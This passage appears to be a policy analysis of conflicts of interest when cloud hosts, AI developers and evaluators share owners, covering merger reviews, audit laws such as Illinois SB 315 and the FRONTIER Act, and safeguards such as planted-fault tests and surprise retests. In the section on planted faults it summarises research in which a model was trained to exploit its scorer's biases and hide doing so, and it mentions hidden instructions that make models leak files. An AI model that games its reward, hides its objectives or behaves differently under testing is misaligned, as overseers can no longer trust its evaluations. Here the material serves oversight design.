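The FTC's five commissioners voted unanimously in January 2025 to publish the partnership study, but they disagreed about its chapter on possible effects on competition. Lina Khan, then the chair, said in an FTC press release that the partnerships could lock developers in, deprive start-ups of what they need to build AI and reveal sensitive information. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson called the chapter speculation because staff had spent less than a year studying only three partnerships (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). He also wanted the FTC to prevent big technology companies from controlling AI innovators to protect themselves from competition. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined his dissent but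 valued the new detail on the contracts (Holyoak, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*). She suggested that the FTC might later examine whether such contracts restrict free speech.

Neither dissent discusses safety testing or disputes the study's description of the contracts, so an auditor can use that description without accepting the predictions. Ferguson became chairman a few days later.

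The partnerships avoided the advance filing that large US mergers require. According to Weber and Levesque's *Cloud service-AI partnerships*, Microsoft's investment didn't count as control, and OpenAI was exempt as a nonprofit. Amazon and Google had lent Anthropic money through convertible notes, which need no filing until they turn into shares. An unreported deal can still be illegal, but the authorities have to find it themselves. It may also be a first step toward a takeover of the developer, which some of the companies treated as a possibility in documents that FTC staff saw.

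The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked at the same three partnerships and concluded that it couldn't review any of them as mergers.

| Deal | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | CMA, September 2024: no merger to review | Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' UK market share were too small |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | CMA, November 2024: no merger to review | Alphabet had not gained material influence over Anthropic |
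| Microsoft and OpenAI | CMA, March 2025: no merger to review | Microsoft's influence had not grown into control |
| SpaceX and xAI | No known antitrust review | Possibly exempt because Elon Musk controlled both |

UK law recognizes three levels of control, from lowest to highest: material influence, control in practice and legal control. The law firm Macfarlanes explains that a merger takes place only when a company gains control or moves up a level. The CMA found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, so its later investments counted as a merger only if they gave it control in practice.

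The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* page shows that the authority asked for comments in December 2023, opened its formal inquiry on March 4, 2025, and closed it the next day. National Technology News' *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* quotes the CMA as saying this was not "a finding that no competition concerns arise", so a company that cites the decision as proof that its partnership is harmless overstates it. The Amazon decision is also out of date, because Anthropic has since grown so much that its UK sales are probably no longer too small for review. But the CMA would generally need a new deal, or an increase in Amazon's influence, before it could look again.

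Bloomberg Government's *Sullivan & Cromwell, Gibson Dunn Guide Musk's SpaceX, xAI Merger* (2026) reports that SpaceX's purchase of xAI was announced on February 2, 2026. The purchase put an AI developer under the same ownership as a large defense contractor. Consilium Law points out that US rules exempt a merger from advance filing if the same person already controls both companies, as Musk may have done. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports a government clearance that March, but it was for Tesla's small stake in SpaceX. Merger law focuses on changes of control, so it can miss an owner who combines roles he already controls.

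### Cloud investigations in 2026

European and British authorities have paid more attention to the cloud business itself. On June 25, 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should be designated "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, although neither met the law's numerical thresholds, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). TMTPost's *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人* reports that one reason was that AI tools and partnerships have become decisive when businesses choose a cloud. Stan's *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to make the designation final that month, so an auditor should check whether it has. The companies would have six months to comply after a final designation.

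Designation would help prevent spying, because the Act bans gatekeepers from using their business customers' nonpublic data to compete with those customers. A developer that rented Amazon's machines could then complain to the Commission as well as rely on its contract.

The CMA has been gentler. In March 2026 it accepted nonbinding promises from Amazon and Microsoft to make it cheaper and easier to move between clouds, according to Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026). On October 16 it said the two companies could do more and kept a full investigation under review, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026). The same day, it proposed to designate Microsoft as having "strategic market status" in business software, which would let it set special rules for the company later. The final decision is due by February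 13, 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026). Easier switching would help a developer leave a host that treated it badly, but also one that had asked difficult questions about a model.

### Two missile mergers

The FTC treated the same problem differently in two defense mergers. Both involved solid rocket motors, which power many missiles and came mainly from two American companies, Orbital ATK and Aerojet Rocketdyne.

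In 2018 Northrop Grumman bought Orbital ATK, which made missile motors, for about $7.8 billion. Northrop competed to build missiles, so the deal would make it a supplier to its own rivals. The FTC allowed the purchase on the condition that Northrop sell motors to competitors on equal terms and keep their confidential information behind a firewall, with a compliance officer appointed by the Pentagon to monitor both.

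In July 2019 Boeing withdrew from the competition to build the next American land-based nuclear missile, saying that Northrop's ownership of the motor business gave it an unfair advantage. The FTC began investigating whether Northrop had complied with the conditions. Northrop, the only remaining bidder, won a $13.3 billion contract in September 2020. Boeing was not a neutral party, since it had wanted to bid jointly with Northrop, and its withdrawal doesn't prove that Northrop broke the order. But the Pentagon ended up with one bidder even though the safeguards were in place.

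Lockheed Martin, another missile builder, agreed to buy Aerojet in December 2020 for $4.4 billion and said it would keep supplying competitors. In January 2022 the FTC sued to block the deal, and Lockheed abandoned it the next month. Aerojet was by then the last large independent supplier of motors, so Lockheed's rivals would have had to buy them from a competitor. L3Harris, which was not one of the main missile builders, bought Aerojet in 2023 without a challenge.

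After the first merger between a large host and an AI developer, other developers can still turn to independent hosts, but after the last one they can't. An authority that judges each deal separately may approve several before it notices that no independent host remains.

US authorities are again willing to accept promises about conduct. Goodwin's example is Boeing's purchase of Spirit AeroSystems, where the settlement combined the sale of some businesses with a promise to keep supplying Boeing's rivals. If an AI merger ended in a similar settlement, its terms would do more for competitors than for safety:

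| Remedy | Effect on competing developers | Effect on the firm's own safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| Supply on equal terms | Keeps their machines running, if someone enforces it | None |
| Firewall | Protects their secrets | None, since testers still know what their employer wants |
| Compliance officer | Makes both promises more credible | Some, but only if the job includes checking tests |
| Blocking the merger | Keeps an independent host available | Lowers the delay cost, but the developer still tests its own model |

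### The case for keeping roles apart

Some scholars would rather ban certain combinations of businesses than supervise them. Khan (2019), in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce*, argued that a dominant platform should not compete with the businesses that depend on it. American law has many precedents. From 1906, for example, railroads could not carry most goods they had produced themselves, because a railroad that also mined coal had reason to treat other mining companies unfairly. Khan argued that such bans are easier to enforce than rules on conduct. A regulator can look up who owns a mine, but it would struggle to judge whether the railroad had treated every shipment fairly. Narechania and Sitaraman (2023), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, apply the idea to AI, where a separation rule could bar cloud companies from building models. They also discuss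 requiring cloud companies to treat all their customers alike.

A ban removes the firm's stake, which a firewall leaves in place. But separating the host from the developer may do less for safety than it seems. In the earlier invented example, reporting a fault cost the integrated firm $160 million, of which $50 million came from idle machines. Selling the data centers would lower that cost to $110 million. But with no cloud customers, the firm would also lose less if the fault came out. If that loss fell from $1 billion to $800 million, hiding the fault would cost $90 million on average, which is still less than reporting it, so the firm would still hide it. And if the firm rented the same machines back under a contract that charged for idle time, the $50 million cost would return.

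A separation rule would therefore have to cover contracts as well as ownership. It would also lose some benefits of integration, such as the ability to slow down or move a faulty model without negotiating.

Separating the evaluator would have fewer drawbacks. A developer needs its own testers to find and fix faults, but they don't have to make the final judgment that a regulator or buyer relies on. An outside evaluator could make that judgment with almost no effect on the developer's ability to fix faults.

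Antitrust courts are unlikely to order either kind of separation on safety grounds. Even after finding that Google had illegally monopolized internet search, a judge declined in 2025 to make the company sell its Chrome browser. The government has appealed. Separating AI roles for safety would probably require a new law, like the one that led Northrop to sell TASC.

### Evidence that reputation can discipline a conflicted firm

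The Glass-Steagall Act, the best-known American separation law, rested partly on a claim that later research contradicted. Before 1933, many commercial banks also sold corporate bonds to the public. A bank that knew a borrower was in trouble could help it issue bonds whose proceeds would repay the bank's own loan. The Act separated the two businesses.

Kroszner and Rajan (1994), in *Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?*, tested whether banks had sold the public bad bonds. They matched bonds sold by commercial banks' securities businesses in the 1920s with similar bonds sold by independent investment banks, and found that the commercial banks' bonds defaulted less often. They concluded that investors knew about the conflict of interest and allowed for it, so banks could sell only high-quality bonds.

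A second paper, published in 1997, compared banks that sold bonds through an internal department with banks that used a separate company with its own board. Investors paid more for bonds of similar quality when a separate company sold them. Customers who understand a conflict of interest may therefore reward a firm for reducing it, even if both businesses keep the same owner.

A developer whose model keeps leaking files will lose business, and its competitors will make sure buyers hear about the leaks. This is a serious argument against assuming that integrated AI firms will mislead their customers. Buyers might trust an integrated firm's test results more if its test lab had a separate board.

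The comparison with the bond market is weaker for rare and severe faults. Investors lost their own money when a bond defaulted, whereas a rogue model may harm people who never bought it. Defaults were also public and, during the Depression, common enough to give buyers a track record. Catastrophic AI failures would be too rare for that, and failures on a classified network may stay secret. Bond buyers could also compare many sellers, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. Reputation is therefore most likely to work for faults that customers will soon encounter themselves.

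### When rivals agree to wait

Antitrust law can also hinder safety. Suppose three developers discover that hidden instructions can make all their models leak files. None wants to delay its launch alone, because its customers would go to the other two, so they agree to wait two months while they work on a fix.

If competing developers agreed to delay their products, a court could see this as an agreement to restrict supply, which the Sherman Act may forbid whatever their motives. Anyone harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses. The developers could argue that the delay made their products better, but under the *Professional Engineers* decision, they could not argue that competition itself was too dangerous.

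Antitrust enforcers have reason to be suspicious of safety agreements between competitors. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of using a joint program on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled without admitting the charge. AI developers could likewise agree on a delay in the name of safety that actually gave the slowest of them time to catch up, or agree not to publish embarrassing test results.

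Safety standards are open to similar abuse. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit had packed a meeting of a fire safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of the association's electrical code. The Supreme Court held that Allied Tube, one of the steel conduit makers, could be liable. If developers write a common safety test, people without a stake in the result should have real influence over it.

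Some kinds of cooperation carry less risk:

- **Sharing a description of the fault.** In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. A similar approach should work for AI faults if developers leave out prices, customers and launch dates.
- **Joint research on a fix.** US law protects some joint research from triple damages if the companies notify the government.
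- **Deciding separately.** Each developer can delay its own launch after hearing about the fault, as OpenAI did on its own in August 2026. It should record its reasons and should not ask its rivals what they plan to do.
- **Asking first.** Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement, although the answer may take longer than the delay they want.

In December 2024, the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their 2000 guidance on cooperation among competitors. Goodwin reports that the agencies asked for comments on possible new guidance in February 2026. Developers could use that process to ask for a clear rule on safety delays. A regulator with the legal power to do so could also impose the same two-month delay on all three developers, who would then need no agreement among themselves.

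## Putting safeguards together and checking that they work

Several new laws and bills bring outside auditors into frontier developers without breaking the companies up. They mostly let the developer pick the auditor, so a regulator or buyer dealing with an integrated firm has to add its own terms and check whether they work.

### What the law requires

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Outside evaluation |
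|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | The developer describes its use of third parties |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; start date unverified | The developer describes its use of third parties |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; audits start in January 2028 | Yearly audit by a third party |
| Connecticut pilot | Enacted; whether the state has licensed anyone is unverified | Up to five IVOs |
| EU Code of Practice | In use, but voluntary | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |
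| FRONTIER Act | Before a House committee in September; sponsors now revising it | Yearly audit, plus a licensed IVO for the largest developers |

Illinois has gone furthest, with a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of large developers. The first audits are due from January 1, 2028, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). California and New York require much less. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* points out that a developer there only has to describe how it uses third parties, so one that hardly uses them can comply by saying so.

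The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signing, has an auditor report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements, chiefly that it publish a safety framework and follow it. The auditor also assesses the firm's internal controls. Nobody has to judge whether the framework is adequate, so a developer that promises only a few easy tests and runs them can pass.

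The auditor must get all the materials it reasonably needs, but the developer can forbid copying, restrict note-taking and insist that the work happen on its premises. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials get the redacted copy too.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to providing a test of the model itself. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, though Meta declined to in 2025. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception could apply often because so few evaluators are available.

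Under the FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenue above $50 million would need a yearly audit much like the Illinois one. Those that had spent at least $10 billion and had revenue above $5 billion would also have to retain a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not soften or delay a report before the government saw it.

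The government could also order an extra assessment at any time to check an earlier finding. But the developer would still choose its IVO, so the IVO would still have the incentive to be lenient that Weil worries about.

The bill would also protect IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes unless they were guilty of willful misconduct. Without some protection, a single disaster could bankrupt any evaluator, and few would take the job. But the protection would also remove the threat of lawsuits that keeps financial auditors careful, so the main penalty left would be losing the license. The government would have to revoke the license if models the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had flagged the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. An IVO would therefore be safer reporting a possible fault than keeping quiet.

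The fines in both texts are small compared with the cost of a delayed launch. Illinois can fine a firm up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the invented case, reporting a fault cost the integrated firm $50 million more than hiding it, and a hidden fault had a 10 percent chance of being discovered. A $3 million fine would therefore add only $300,000 to the expected cost of hiding. The federal bill's fine of $1 million a day would offset the $50 million difference only if the law covered the fault and the violation lasted 500 days.

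The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). On November 19, Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, Targeted News Service reported. Nat Purser of AVERI praised the July version's auditing rules in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

If the bill passes, the Illinois audits may never happen. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on third-party audits, transparency about catastrophic risk and incident reporting, and names the Illinois law as a target. A buyer who wants an audit in 2028 should write it into the contract now.

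### Who counts as having a financial interest

The Illinois law bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has "a financial interest in the other party". The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same words for its yearly audit. Neither text defines "financial interest". Both define "affiliate" and use the term to decide which developers are large, but neither mentions affiliates in its clause on financial interests.

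Suppose the auditor spends $4 million a year on cloud services from the developer's parent company, at a discount worth $1 million. If a financial interest means only shares or debt, the auditor has none. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* reads the clause more broadly, as barring any financial interest except payment for the audit. But the auditor's contract is with the parent. Even on the broader reading, the clause would cover that contract only if a court treated the parent and the developer as one party, or if a single company both trained the model and rented out the machines.

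The broad reading would ban all cloud customers from auditing Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Almost every evaluator rents machines from these companies, so almost nobody would be left to audit them. A workable rule would ban discounts and other special terms, and limit how much evaluators can rent on ordinary terms.

Suppose an investment fund owns 20 percent of the auditor and 10 percent of the developer. Neither company owns any part of the other, so the clause doesn't seem to apply, though this is very close to the Moody's and Berkshire case.

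| Tie | Barred by the clause? | Wording a contract could add |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor owns shares in the developer | Yes | None needed |
| Developer owns part of the auditor | Yes | None needed |
| Auditor owns shares in the developer's parent | Unclear | Treat affiliates as the developer |
| Auditor is a large cloud customer of the parent | Probably not | No discounts or credits; a cap on spending |
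| One investor owns part of both | Probably not | No shared owner above 5 percent of each |
| Auditor advises the parent's defense business | Probably not | No other paid work for any affiliate |

A regulator has a good argument for reading the clause more widely, because the law also requires an "independent" audit that follows generally accepted auditing standards, and US rules for financial audits treat a client's affiliates as part of the client. A developer could reply that accountants wrote those standards for company accounts. Until a court decides, it's cheaper to settle the matter by contract.

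The licensing rules for IVOs could be stricter. The federal bill would require an IVO to show its independence "from the artificial intelligence industry" and to report where its money comes from. Taken literally, the independence requirement would disqualify every IVO, since developers would pay them. The bill leaves the details to regulations due within 180 days of enactment.

The ownership disclosure rules are weaker for publicly traded developers than for private ones. Under the engrossed Illinois text, a private developer must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. If the developer or its parent is publicly traded, it must list only owners of 50 percent or more. The requirement starts in January 2027, two months after Anthropic's stock market listing. Anthropic would not have to list Amazon or Google, whose ownership is capped at 12 and 14.99 percent. The federal bill copies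 these thresholds.

### When the government does the testing

Government testers don't depend on developers for fees. They can use classified knowledge of how attackers work, and they can test models on classified networks. They can also work quickly, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with its report on escaped agents.

But the US government is also the developers' customer and their regulator. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) describes an order from early June that set up voluntary government reviews of advanced models and aims to make it easier for agencies to get cybersecurity tools, potentially including frontier models. Officials who badly want a model for their own defense have a conflict of interest when they judge whether it is safe to release.

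A developer's conflict of interest mostly pushes its tests toward leniency, while the government's can push either way. On June 12, less than two weeks after the executive order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, then let them return on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, argues that such steps amount to licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

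Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court at the time. The timing alone doesn't show that Commerce was punishing the company, and Commerce may have had strong technical grounds. The public needs to see the evidence behind such an order to judge whether it was punitive or technically justified, but in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Buyers can't rely much on a government pass or ban without knowing what the testers did.

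The FRONTIER Act would put some limits on this power. According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary would need a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk to suspend a model. A preliminary finding would allow a suspension of up to 45 days, and a full order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the same grounds, though an export-control order on other grounds might still be possible.

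The official who licenses the IVOs would be less independent. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the Commerce Secretary would appoint this Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, unlike the department's other under secretaries, and that the bill never mentions the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's own AI tester. In June, OpenAI proposed that Congress strengthen CAISI, write the state rules into federal law and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Developers would then answer to one federal tester instead of several states, but that tester would be part of a government that buys OpenAI's models.

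Government tests are still worth having under certain conditions. The office that tests a model should be separate from the one that wants to use it. The testing office should publish its methods and raw results, and explain in writing any verdict that departs from them. Where possible, a second government should repeat the tests that determined the verdict. The British institute, for example, has no stake in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

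### A package for one firm

The invented firm holds all four roles and is about to sell its model to the army. Six decisions determine what the army learns and what users get: which tests count, who runs them, which version of the model is tested, how the scores are interpreted, who sees the results, and whether the model goes into service. Without safeguards, the firm makes all six. The table, whose costs are invented, ranks eight safeguards by how much of that control each takes from the firm.

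| Safeguard | Conflict it addresses | What the firm no longer controls | Yearly cost | Weakness left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The regulator assigns an evaluator and pays it from a separate account | Testers work for the developer | Which tests count, who runs them, what the numbers mean | $3 million | Few qualified groups; the firm still supplies the model |
| 2. Reports go to the army, the regulator and the firm at once | The firm loses by spreading bad news | Who hears, and when | $0.1 million | Covers only what the evaluator found |
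| 3. Servers run only versions with a recorded evaluation | One boss runs both the launch and the data centers | Whether an untested version reaches users | $1 million | The firm's own engineers maintain the lock |
| 4. A second team repeats a random fifth of the tests on the live service | The firm could supply a specially prepared version | Which version gets tested | $0.6 million | Poor at catching lenient judgments |
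| 5. The army takes its advice on AI risk from someone with no model to sell | The firm advises on its own product | What the army hears before buying | No extra cost; the $5 million fee moves | The adviser knows less about coming models |
| 6. Staff can report to an outside office | Managers can block bad news | Nothing directly | $0.2 million | Staff can't report a fault nobody looked for |
| 7. Directors with no launch duties set the testers' pay | Launch managers can punish testers | Nothing directly | $0.1 million | The lab has the same owner |
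| 8. A firewall protects data about competitors' models | The host can spy on its customers | Nothing about its own tests | $1 million | Testers still know what their employer wants |

The assigned evaluator comes first because it removes three of the six decisions, and evidence from Gujarat suggests that this kind of change works when someone also rechecks the results. Simultaneous reporting is second because it costs almost nothing and a buyer can get it with one sentence in a contract. The server lock ranks lower because it only stops the firm from releasing a model that nobody outside has evaluated. It might have been first if it also stopped a release after a bad result. The army can go further for its own copy by refusing delivery.

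The lower-ranked safeguards are still useful. The firewall is last because the ranking is based on control over safety results, and it would rank much higher on a list about fair competition. Protecting the testers also helps the firm, because its own lab will continue to find most of the faults.

In this example, the eight safeguards cost $6 million a year, while one delayed launch costs $150 million. If the evaluator starts only when the in-house tests end, every release is delayed by several weeks. The evaluator should therefore start on a near-final version and repeat the important tests on the final one.

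For a classified network, the contract should also set a deadline, such as 30 days, for the army to give the regulator an unclassified description of any fault it finds. The army has its own reasons not to disclose faults, so the contract should name an official outside the buying office who can enforce the deadline.

Using the earlier figures, suppose the evaluator tests the model before launch and would catch half of the faults that the firm missed or hid. A firm that hides a known fault then has a 50% chance of being caught and paying $160 million for the delay and repair plus a $100 million penalty. If it isn't caught, its expected cost is still $110 million. Hiding the fault therefore costs $185 million on average, while reporting it costs $160 million, so the firm reports it.

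It is still cheaper for the firm not to look for the fault, though. If it doesn't look, it pays $160 million if the evaluator finds the fault and faces an expected cost of $100 million if the evaluator misses it, an average of $130 million. A good outside evaluator can therefore get the firm to disclose the faults it knows about without giving it enough reason to look for others. A penalty of more than $30 million for skipping a required test would make looking the cheaper choice. The army pays $100 million a year for the model, so it could impose a large enough penalty by withholding four months' payment until the firm hands over a full list of its tests, with the results.

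### Planted faults and surprise retests

Safeguards like these can be formally in place and still do nothing. Someone other than the evaluator should check them, most directly by planting a fault and seeing who finds it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could query the model but not see its weights or training data, failed. One exercise with four teams proves little about evaluators in general, but it is a reason to treat limited access as a weakness in an evaluation.

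For the invented firm, the regulator could order ten altered copies of the model, each with a different fault, and mix them with the genuine versions that the evaluator tests. If the evaluator finds seven, its true success rate could be from about 35 to 93 percent, so the regulator should combine results over several years. The firm's engineers have to build the copies because they hold the weights. As few engineers as possible should know which versions have faults, and the altered copies should never reach the servers that customers use.

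The regulator could also test the reporting chain. With one director's knowledge, it could insert a false finding of 6 leaks in 400 trials into the in-house test queue and time how long the finding takes to reach the board. If it never does, the firm has a reporting problem that better testing won't fix.

Surprise retests check whether customers get the model that the evaluator saw. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognized official emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. The deception came to light after researchers measured the exhaust on the road. The second team should likewise test through ordinary customer accounts, on dates the firm doesn't know and with questions it hasn't seen.

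Some difference between two tests is normal. If the firm reported 6 leaks in 400 trials and a retest of the same size finds 9, the difference can easily be due to chance. If the retest finds 20, chance would be hard to accept as the explanation, because two honestly run tests of the same model would differ by that much less than 1% of the time.

### Comparing the firm's list with the evaluator's

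The firm and the evaluator should each list the faults they have found before seeing the other's list, so that the overlap can be used to estimate how many faults both have missed. Suppose the firm has 20, the evaluator has 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The firm found 10 of the evaluator's 15, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the faults, there are about 30 in total. The two lists together contain 25, so roughly 5 remain undiscovered. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

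The estimate assumes that the two teams work independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. If both run the same standard tests, they will find the same easy faults, and more than 5 faults will remain. The method is therefore more useful for showing that many faults remain than for showing that few do.

The firm may have missed the five faults that only the evaluator found, or it may have known about them and left them off its list. Its test logs and internal messages should show which, so the evaluator's contract should include the right to read them.

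### Whether staff use the channel

The engrossed Illinois text protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the state, to federal authorities or to someone inside the firm with the power to act. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter.

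The special protection covers reports of a serious danger from a catastrophic risk and reports of a violation of the Act. A tester might complain that a manager refused to order more trials after the 6 leaks. A leaked file is not a catastrophe, but the tester would be protected if the framework promised such trials, because a large developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework. A data center engineer who saw an unapproved version running might not count as a covered employee and would then have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. An outside contractor's position is even less clear. The army's contract can require the firm to extend the same protection to all of them.

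Federal law may not fill the gap. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says a draft bill from June included whistleblower protections, but *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act no longer included them in July. Members of the public could still send in reports. The sponsors' summary does not list whistleblower rules among the state rules the bill would block, so the state protections might survive.

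An internal reporting channel that nobody uses is usually a bad sign. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, found that companies whose employees made more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. More reports probably mean that staff trust the system, though well-run companies may have both better channels and fewer lawsuits. A checker should ask how many reports came in, how long replies took and whether the people who reported still work there. An anonymous survey can show whether staff know the channel exists and would dare to use it, and Boeing's 2016 survey contained a warning of this kind.

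### When evaluators lose the argument

The firm should log every case in which someone overruled a tester or evaluator who advised waiting. Each entry should include the advice verbatim, the name of the person who overruled it, the reason, and what happened to the model afterward. Overruling an evaluator is sometimes right. If the firm overruled five warnings and none of the faults appeared in use, its evaluators may be too cautious, but if three of the five appeared, the person who overruled the warnings should lose the power to do so.

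An empty log is harder to interpret. The leaders may have accepted every warning, in which case some releases should have been delayed. Or the evaluators may have stopped giving warnings they expected the leaders to overrule. Comparing early drafts of their reports with the final versions can reveal this, as can a list of people who left or changed jobs soon after objecting. At Andersen, such a list would have included Carl Bass, who was removed from work on Enron after he objected to its accounting.

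### What a failing safeguard looks like

After two years, checks on the invented firm's safeguards might reveal problems that its good record doesn't show. The evaluator has passed all eight of the firm's models, the hotline has received no complaints, and nobody has overruled a tester. But the evaluator found only 2 of 10 planted faults, and five of its eight reports arrived after launch because the firm was slow to grant access. The firm's engineers also bypassed the server lock three times for "urgent" updates, and the same vice president approved each one.

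Safeguards can fail even when the evaluator is honest. An evaluator with too little time and access will pass nearly everything, and a firm will override a lock that is easy to override when a launch is late. The regulator can start the evaluation period only when the evaluator has full access, require an outside signature for every override, and replace an evaluator that misses too many planted faults. But if the evaluator missed them because it could only query the model, a replacement with the same access would probably miss them too.

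The contract should set the consequences while the army can still walk away. For example, if the evaluator finds fewer than half of the planted faults, the passes it gave earlier could be suspended until a second team repeats the main tests. If the firm bypasses the lock twice in a year, the army could run the model on another company's machines. That second term would be of little use unless the army had already paid for a working copy elsewhere.
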